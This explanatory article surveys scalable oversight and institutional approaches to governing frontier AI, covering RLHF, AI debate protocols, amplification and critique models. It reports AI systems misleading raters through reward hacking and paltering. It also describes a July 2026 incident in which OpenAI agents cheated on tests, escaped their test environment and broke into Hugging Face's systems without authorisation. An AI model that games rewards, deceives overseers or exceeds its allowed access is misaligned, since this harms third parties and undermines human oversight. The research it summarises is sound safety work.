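# Scalable oversight and public-private institutions as ways to govern frontier AI

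## What problem are the two proposals meant to solve?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Governing frontier AI means setting limits on what these companies and their models may do, and checking whether they stay within those limits.

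Two proposals recur in discussions of how to govern frontier AI. The first, scalable oversight, is a family of technical methods for keeping supervision reliable when an AI system is more capable than its overseer (the person, team or model that checks its work). The best-known method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. The second proposal is institutional. Governments, AI companies and independent experts would set and check safety standards together, on the reasoning that the companies have most of the knowledge and governments have most of the authority.

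Both proposals are meant to address the worry that overseers know less than those they oversee. This problem already arises in ordinary chatbot training.

### Training on ratings

A language model fresh from its initial training on large amounts of text can continue a passage, but it does not reliably follow an instruction. Companies close much of that gap with human feedback training, which the technical literature calls RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its GPT-3 model:

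1. People write sample answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new prompt, and hired raters rank them. OpenAI's raters saw between four and nine answers at a time, so a single ranking supplied between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. For a pair in which the rater preferred answer w to answer l, training raises the quantity log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. In plain words, the preferred answer should get the higher number.
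4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to where it stood after step 1, because a model that optimizes too hard against the reward model's scores starts to exploit their errors.

AI feedback training (RLAIF) changes only step 2. Another model compares the answers, usually using written instructions on what makes an answer good. This costs far less than paying people to compare them, and humans now supervise by choosing the instructions and the rating model. Blind spots in the rating model can therefore do the same damage that human raters' blind spots did before.

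After step 1, the only information about quality that training receives is which answer won each comparison. That is enough as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list. Program A is correct. Program B keeps a running maximum that starts at zero, so it fails when every number is negative. Given −5 and −2, it returns 0, which is not in the list. The rater tests both programs on 3, 9, 4 and then on 12, 7, and both pass. The rater prefers Program B because its explanation is clearer, and the reward model receives one more example in which an answer like B beats an answer like A. A single mistake of this kind matters little, but over thousands of comparisons, training steadily pushes the model to write reassuring explanations without pushing it to handle negative numbers.

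Real raters work roughly like this. In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The paper also distinguishes three things that words like "reward" tend to blur: whether an answer is correct, whether it looks correct to a person with limited time, and whether the reward model predicts that it will look correct. Training directly optimizes the reward model's prediction, so it improves correctness only to the extent that the prediction tracks correctness.

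### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high rating by exploiting errors in the rating instead of doing the task well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them. If designers reward it for using bleach because robots that clean well use a lot of it, the robot can earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this last case Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

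Amodei and colleagues thought that dismissing each of these as one designer's mistake in choosing an objective misses the general causes. Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they reward something correlated with it, and the correlation breaks down when a capable system optimizes hard. They also pointed out that a system that has found an easy source of reward will tend not to give it up.

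Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training on human feedback teaches a model to mislead its raters. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. People also became more likely to approve wrong answers, with the share approved rising from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one of the question-answering set-ups.

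Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code. Their critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of the result to bugs. The reward model never received the story the questions were about. The model in training received so little of it that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases nobody could have worked out the answer. When the three researchers supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human raters, so the critique does not settle the matter either, but the sizes of the original effects now deserve little trust.

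The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for the numbers. Even the ICLR Blogposts critique accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. A reward model that cannot see the story, much like the rater with the two lists of numbers, has little to judge by except how the answer sounds. Fluri and his co-workers could fix that by giving the model the story, but when a task is beyond the rater's understanding, there may be no equivalent information to provide.

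*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment that points the same way. Human feedback training brought the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80 per cent. On one benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6 per cent and paltering, the use of true statements to leave a false impression, rose by 57.8 per cent. Increases elsewhere were roughly 8 to 10 per cent. The ratings recorded satisfaction, so this is evidence that answers can win more approval while becoming less candid. It does not show whether the raters would have caught the misleading passages had they looked harder.

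### From scarce supervision to outmatched supervision

The 2016 paper treats scalable oversight as a problem of limited time for evaluation. The designers of a cleaning robot know what they want from it, or can at least find out by having the user spend a few hours inspecting the office and report how happy they are with it. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, with occasional thorough inspections to make sure those signals are reliable. For instance, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, even though it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost.

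Amodei and colleagues formalized the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is scored on all of them, and the aim is for it to learn almost as well as if it had seen every reward. A robot does best under these conditions by learning which easily observed signals predict the result of a thorough inspection. Sweeping a mess under the rug would make those signals unreliable, so a robot that had learned this way would avoid it.

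All of this assumes that the thorough inspection gets the right answer. The designers could buy more inspections with more money, and unlimited money would eliminate the problem.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, cite the 2016 paper for the term but use it for a harder problem, supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision to work when models have knowledge the supervisors lack, and even when models intentionally try to mislead them. Their example, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is a group of people with no medical training who try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without consulting a doctor or a medical text. They can repeat a question many times, compare the answers and ask for evidence, but they still have no straightforward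 way to be certain that any decision is right. Another week would help a little but would not give them a doctor's expertise.

The term therefore came to refer to supervisors who cannot reliably judge a system's work, rather than to a shortage of supervision. That shortage is still a problem, and experiments often use it to imitate the newer one. Wen and colleagues, for example, gave raters three minutes with a story of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the correct answers came from people who had read without a time limit. This is convenient for research because the results can be marked against known answers. But a method that helps a hurried rater has not yet been shown to help one who could never have found the answer.

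The change also rules out one of the older remedies. The 2016 paper lists, among its defences against reward hacking, a reward function that is itself an agent and looks for cases where the system scored well but a person would have scored it lower. The paper adds that this checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. Scalable oversight in the later sense has to work with a checker that is weaker, at least on its own.

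*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that people need scalable oversight for tasks that are, by definition, hard for them to evaluate, so they also struggle to verify that a method of scalable oversight has worked. When an AI system trained with the best available method does something that looks wrong, either it is misbehaving or it has detected something its overseer missed. The overseer has to decide whether to step in without knowing which.

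### Supervising the developer

So far, "oversight" has meant a developer supervising a model. In politics and law, it more often means society supervising the developer through governments and independent bodies. The two can fail separately. A company might supervise its models well but show nobody how, and a strict regulator might collect complete paperwork from a company whose supervision of its models does not work.

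Society's side of the job relies on evaluations, standards and third-party audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a company might give its model a set of flawed programs and count how many it breaks into. Judging whether the model is safe to release also requires a standard, which is a written requirement that a model or a company's practice can be checked against, such as a rule that the company must restrict access if the count is above a certain number. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the company's safety claims and practices, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the company's word. In this example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the test properly, reported the count honestly and restricted access if the rule required it.

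An auditor, like a rater, sees only a selection of the evidence. The company knows which tests it ran and dropped, how hard it tried to draw out a model's abilities, and what its staff worry about. Goodhart's law applies here too, since a company that gains from passing a test can prepare its model for that test. Much of the company's advantage over the auditor consists of records that a law can compel it to hand over, while a rater who can't understand a proof has no such legal remedy. Even with the records, however, the auditor has to judge whether the company's supervision of its model works, and for that the auditor also needs an answer to the developer's problem.

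An incident in July 2026 strained both kinds of oversight. During internal tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and, without authorisation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and lists reward hacking among the main causes, because the agents were trying to cheat on their tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and Anthropic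 had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

OpenAI's supervision of its models had gone wrong well before July. In one training task, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced complex cheating of this sort, which increased over a run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the breach. An internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but those handling a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

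Afterwards, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to carry out an outside check, and they spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The check did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

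## How can a debate between AI systems help a weaker judge?

The researchers who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack had no reliable way to tell which passages in the transcripts mattered. Debate is a proposed solution in which a second AI system is rewarded for exposing the first system's errors, which shows the judge where to look.

### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game that runs as follows:

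1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so neither debater gains by covering for the other. Developers would run many such games and use reinforcement learning to make winning play more likely. After training, they could stop the game at step 2 and use the answer.

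A debate gives the rater help that ordinary human feedback training does not. In the earlier example of the two programs, a debater arguing for Program A would have told the rater to try negative numbers, so the rater could have found the weak spot with one test instead of guessing where to look.

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Where it holds, they hope well-trained debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a false statement gives the opponent a way to win.

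A debate follows a single line of argument. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They argue about the passport without going through the beaches and the weather. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway loses, because switching concedes that its original answer failed. The full tree of arguments about holidays is far too big to show anyone, but if both sides choose their strongest reply at each step, a single path through the tree is evidence about all of it.

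### An example with 1,024 invoices

Suppose an AI system, the claimant, reports that a company's 1,024 invoices come to £500,300. The true total is £500,000, but the claimant has counted a £150 invoice as £450. A second system, the challenger, disputes the claimant's total. The judge has time to read only one invoice.

The claimant has to split its total into two subtotals, £240,000 for invoices 1 to 512 and £260,300 for invoices 513 to 1,024, and the judge confirms that these add up to £500,300. If the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong, and the challenger names the second. The claimant then splits those invoices into two groups of 256, the challenger names a group, and so on. After ten splits one invoice remains, number 700, for which the claimant has committed to £450. The judge reads it, sees £150 and awards the win to the challenger.

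The claimant would still have lost if it had put £100 of the excess in one half and £200 in the other, because both subtotals would be wrong and the challenger could pursue either. An honest claimant that gives correct subtotals throughout wins, because the debate ends at a correct invoice whichever halves the challenger names.

The judge did ten small additions and read one invoice instead of 1,024. This worked only if the judge saw the real invoice and the claimant could not revise its earlier subtotals. The most demanding condition was that the challenger had to know which half was wrong at every step, which in practice meant adding up the invoices itself, so the debate saved work only for the judge. A challenger that chose halves at random would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false entry.

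### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count prime numbers. There are 2ⁿ numbers with up to n binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime takes only about n steps, and then the judge tests one number. When n is 200, about 200 steps replace a search through more than 10⁶⁰ numbers.

Their general result comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources it takes to solve them. It models the judge as a computer with polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Two classes of problem matter here:

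- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that such a judge can check. Finding a school timetable without clashes may take a very long search, but checking a finished timetable is quick.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs here, since a computer can go through the numbers one by one and keep only the running count. So does working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

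If a single AI system gives the judge its solution, the judge can decide problems in NP. With two debaters and optimal play, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

The extra reach comes from the replies. Let H be the judge's check and q the question. A lone system wins if there is a solution x for which H(q, x) comes out true. Once an opponent can answer, the claimant needs an x that survives every possible reply y. With more turns, the condition for winning becomes

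∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A chess player reasons the same way in looking for a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape cover all of PSPACE.

According to a theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992, a judge who questions a single system at random, instead of just reading its proof, can also reach PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why a second debater is still useful. Shamir's theorem applies to tasks with mathematically precise definitions, but it fails when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is sound. Making two provers compete still works in such cases.

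### Why optimal play is a strong assumption

Optimal play means each debater makes the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find. In the prime-counting debate, the claimant must know exactly how many primes lie in each range. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, or about 10³⁰ when n is 200. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

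Training might also fail to find good play or to maintain it. The 2018 paper describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose easily when their opponent starts lying again. The theorem also doesn't establish whether nearly optimal play is nearly honest. And if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may tell lies that its opponent can't refute, which is a reason to have the same model play both sides. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticizes the 2018 paper for neither formalizing nor analysing its game. The criticism is fair at least about the results of training, for which Irving and his co-authors offer hopes rather than proofs.

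Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. By analogy with complexity theory, there should be a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. Nobody can derive from theory whether people are above that threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for experiments with human judges to find out, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage when people judge.

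### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which can defeat even a careful judge. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debater can defend a false claim even when its opponent knows the claim is false. Its example is a number x that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The claimant insists that x is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and asserts that none of them contains a factor of x. The challenger has run the test, so it knows that at least one of these assertions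 is false. To say which one, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers like x, which is why RSA encryption is secure. The claimant doesn't know where the factors are either. Whichever interval the challenger picks, the claimant can divide it again until the debate reaches a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor.

The challenger with the invoices could add up each half. Here, the challenger knows that the total is wrong but can't do the sums.

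Changing the judge's instructions doesn't help much. If the judge believes any challenger who claims there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest challenger can make the same claim to defeat every long, correct argument. If the judge insists on seeing the faulty step, the obfuscated argument wins. The judge also can't reject every long argument with many steps that would each be fatal if wrong, because honest arguments can have this form too.

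The PSPACE theorem doesn't capture this problem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who could factor x. With real debaters, the liar may need only polynomial time to build an argument that takes exponential time to refute.

### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, avoids obfuscation by giving up the repeated splitting. The claimant writes out every step of its reasoning, the challenger points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation. The paper proves that an honest debater with polynomial time can win against a dishonest one with unlimited time, and that the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is. In the prime-number case, the claimant would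 have to write out a check of every possible factor and could never finish.

People don't always agree, so the paper includes a version of debate for uncertain judgements. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. The claimant drops one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, human raters read the study, and the claimant wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

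This version is efficient only if the final result is not too sensitive to any of the human answers. In the paper, a number K measures this sensitivity. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the reasoning. With K equal to 1, though, the formula in the published protocol still gives about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. The formula's constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a machine-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, but 20 million judgements is far from practical.

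The larger limitation is that someone must be able to write the full argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Spelling the reasoning out for people multiplies its length, and the result can be too long for any system to produce. Repeatedly splitting a claim was originally attractive because the debaters spell out only the part in dispute, so no one has to write the full argument.

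### Making the opponent estimate

Prover-estimator debate brings back the splitting of claims but changes the opponent's job. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how probable each one is, not which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it called the direction correctly.

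Suppose a prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, and it will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from a false subclaim that it can't find itself. But an honest prover who meets an unfairly sceptical estimator can pick a true subclaim with too low a probability and follow it down to the human judgement. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so the win at the end outweighs any earlier losses.

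Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under this protocol if it can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that an honest estimator, with computation comparable to the prover's, can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable and heavily obfuscated. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting claims, and it will reject some true ones because nobody can find a stable argument for them.

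An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the published studies on a drug find that it works, overturning the claim that a majority do would take flaws in a quarter of those favourable studies. The paper gives this claim a sensitivity (ρ) of 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one flawed study could overturn the majority, and ρ would be 50. According to the paper, it is reasonable to distrust an argument that combines many imprecise human judgements but would collapse if one of them changed. Much of science and law probably doesn't depend on such fragile arguments. Computer security is harder, since one bug can be enough for an attacker. For software, the paper proposes that the prover supply enough overlapping tests that no single one decides the matter, which helps only if such tests exist.

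The guarantees can also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so every extra subclaim multiplies the bound by at least eight. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every round. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, it is 1/4,096, while the largest possible final-round reward is 1, so training would have to pick up a faint signal. The prover's average reward does show whether training has worked, because it falls below a known level if the system can't find stable arguments. This would be useful to a developer who wanted to base a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) on debate.

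An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 revision includes them as authors.

Those three and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the claimant says which subclaims are true, and the challenger can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that it can calculate. Suppose the claimant says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported, so a challenger that picks at random from the supposedly favourable ones has at least a one-in-four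 chance of exposing a lie, even if it has no idea which papers were misreported.

These chances multiply over several levels of splitting. With ρ at 4 and five levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a liar, so the developers would have to run several thousand debates to be confident of exposing one. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each split, would take more than nine billion checks. The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas the estimator's winning strategy in the older protocol depends on which prover it faces. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. For the invoices, where one false entry is enough to make the total wrong, picking at random saves no work compared with reading them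 all.

### How much the judge must read, and get right

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) introduce Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be certain of reaching the right verdict. They prove that for essentially every problem debate can decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

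The claimant writes out the whole calculation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, and the challenger names one step in it. The judge reads the step's location, its result and its two inputs. In a calculation of a billion steps, the location takes 30 bits and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 33 bits. The paper gives the example of a question a million bits long, for which the judge reads about 20 bits. This is close to the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question.

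This is a striking result about reading, but it doesn't establish how many human opinions a debate needs. In the proof, the judge checks a single step of logic, and the debaters again have unlimited computation, the assumption that hid the obfuscation problem. The paper lists both matters among its open questions.

Most theory of this kind also treats the human's judgements as the definition of a correct answer, so the human can't be mistaken. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption in a simpler setting, where one person checks selected details of one AI system's claim. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim has about an 82 per cent chance of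 passing ten checks.

Errors like these would cause trouble for Li et al.'s protocol. If judges err once in a hundred debates, an honest claimant would lose about ten of 1,024 debates by mistake, while a dishonest one might expose itself in only one. Having several people settle each final subclaim would reduce the errors but use up some of the human time that debate is supposed to save.

### Can debaters learn from verdicts?

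The proofs so far concern debaters that know or can predict how the judge decides, but in training debaters have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of debates before a judge whose standards the debaters don't know at the start. After each debate, the debaters learn the verdict but never the correct answer, and the paper counts how often the claimant's proposed answer is wrong.

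Wrong verdicts can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning. When a small share of labels are wrong, a standard learner trained directly on labelled examples can still reduce its error rate to about that share. Lechner and her co-authors construct debate problems in which every learner does much worse, because each wrong verdict can cause many wrong answers. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training resembles them, but they suggest that developers can't assume a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time will produce a model that is right as often.

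The same paper identifies problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can never learn. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn about the judge from the verdict, whereas opponents choose them to win. This result doesn't yet justify abandoning adversarial debate, because the cooperating debaters in the proof share the goal of finding the right answers, and debate was meant to solve the problem of giving AI systems that goal. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but decided against it. A developer has no independent definition of honesty to reward, so the two systems could both earn the full reward by agreeing on the same lie.

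## What other methods could let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system?

Debate helps a judge by giving each AI system an opponent that gains from exposing its mistakes. Methods without an opponent include dividing a task into parts small enough for a person to check, and using AI systems to point out faults or apply principles written by people. Weak-to-strong generalization also has no opponent, and it relies on the stronger model to learn more from flawed supervision than its supervisor could teach.

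### Breaking a task into parts

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a 10,000-line program is safe to install. Nobody can read all of it carefully in the time available, but twenty assistants could review 500 lines each, and the engineer could combine their reports. If the assistants are copies of an AI model, the combined verdict can also be used to train the next version.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call this iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

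1. A person splits a question into subquestions, such as whether the login code is sound.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the split.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns to copy the easiest answers. The person can then use those answers to work out slightly harder ones, and the model learns those too. Eventually one copy of the model can do what a whole team did earlier, and the person can lead a team of such copies. To save the person's time, a separate model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

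All of this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from the team.

Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five puzzles, including finding the shortest route between two points in a 64-point network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, they acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence that people can break down a messy real task, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

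*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which AI agents help people rate the work of other agents. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can rate unaided, such as reviewing 500 lines of code. That agent then helps people rate work on a harder task, such as writing the whole program, and developers use those ratings to train a second agent by reinforcement learning. The second agent helps people rate the work of a third, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel, and assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so that the user doesn't have to read every draft.

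The agent in training only needs a rating, so it can learn to write programs that neither the engineer nor the assistants could have written. The method depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as working out the answer. They suggest also asking for an explanation, since checking one is usually easier than coming up with one.

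### How errors add up or hide

Both methods build on the assistants' work, so errors in that work matter. If each of the twenty reviewers is right 98 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For a system of five such programs, the chance that every part of the review is right falls to about 13 per cent. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, accuracy also dropped slightly with each extra layer of splitting, because one correct answer required several correct subanswers.

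Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow from one agent to the next. If developers could keep errors within bounds, they might be able to prove by induction that each agent is trustworthy because the one before it is. The paper suggests having several agents do the same check, or training agents to look for each other's mistakes. A second agent helps less if it is a copy of the first, since it will probably miss the same mistakes.

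More careful reviewers wouldn't solve the other problem. Suppose part 7 of the program deletes customers' files and relies on the calling code to check the user's permission. Part 12 calls part 7 but relies on it to make that check. Each part looks sensible by itself, so all twenty reports can be accurate even though any user can delete everybody's files. The engineer would find the fault only by asking which part checks permission, which the reports give no reason to ask.

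For this reason, Leike and colleagues require the breakdown to cover every aspect of the result. If the ratings leave one out, training may push the agent in any direction on that aspect. An agent that writes programs for the twenty reviewers would earn the same reward with or without the permission check. They propose having one agent draw up the breakdown and another look for omissions, but the method then depends on the second agent noticing what is missing.

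Gaps in the assistants' reviews are more dangerous because of reward hacking, which the paper calls possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. The paper reproduces an earlier experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Fresh human feedback during training can correct a reward model that an agent has learned to exploit. In recursive reward modelling, though, people form that feedback with the assistants' help, so a gap in the assistants' reviews can persist.

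### AI-written critiques

A simpler method is to give the rater a list of suspected faults. In the example of the two programs, a critic could suggest trying negative numbers, just as an opposing debater would. Critique methods assume that people can check a stated fault more easily than they can find it themselves.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. They trained the same model to write the summaries, so that the information it used in writing them would also be available for critiquing them. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles, and showed some of them eight critiques from the model. Those shown the critiques found about 50 per cent more faults.

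Readers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Readers found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71 per cent of the critiques valid when readers had help and 73 per cent when they didn't, so accuracy was only slightly lower with help. Readers still decided which critiques to use, how serious each fault was and what rating the summary deserved.

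Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew. This is a problem for oversight because a warning that doesn't identify the flaw gives people nothing to check. The tests couldn't establish whether the models were unable to describe the flaw or just didn't.

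OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code based on GPT-4. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and recorded what they had done. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the edited code.
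3. The contractors rated the critiques, knowing which bugs a good one should mention.
4. The developers used these ratings for human feedback training of the critic.

Planting the bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. They agreed less about which critique was better when the code was unedited, and critics trained only on ratings of unedited code performed much worse. But contractors can plant only bugs they understand. A critic trained on planted bugs may still find deeper faults, though its training doesn't directly reward finding them.

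On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. They came from the pool of people who rated code for ChatGPT's training, though they weren't the best reviewers available.

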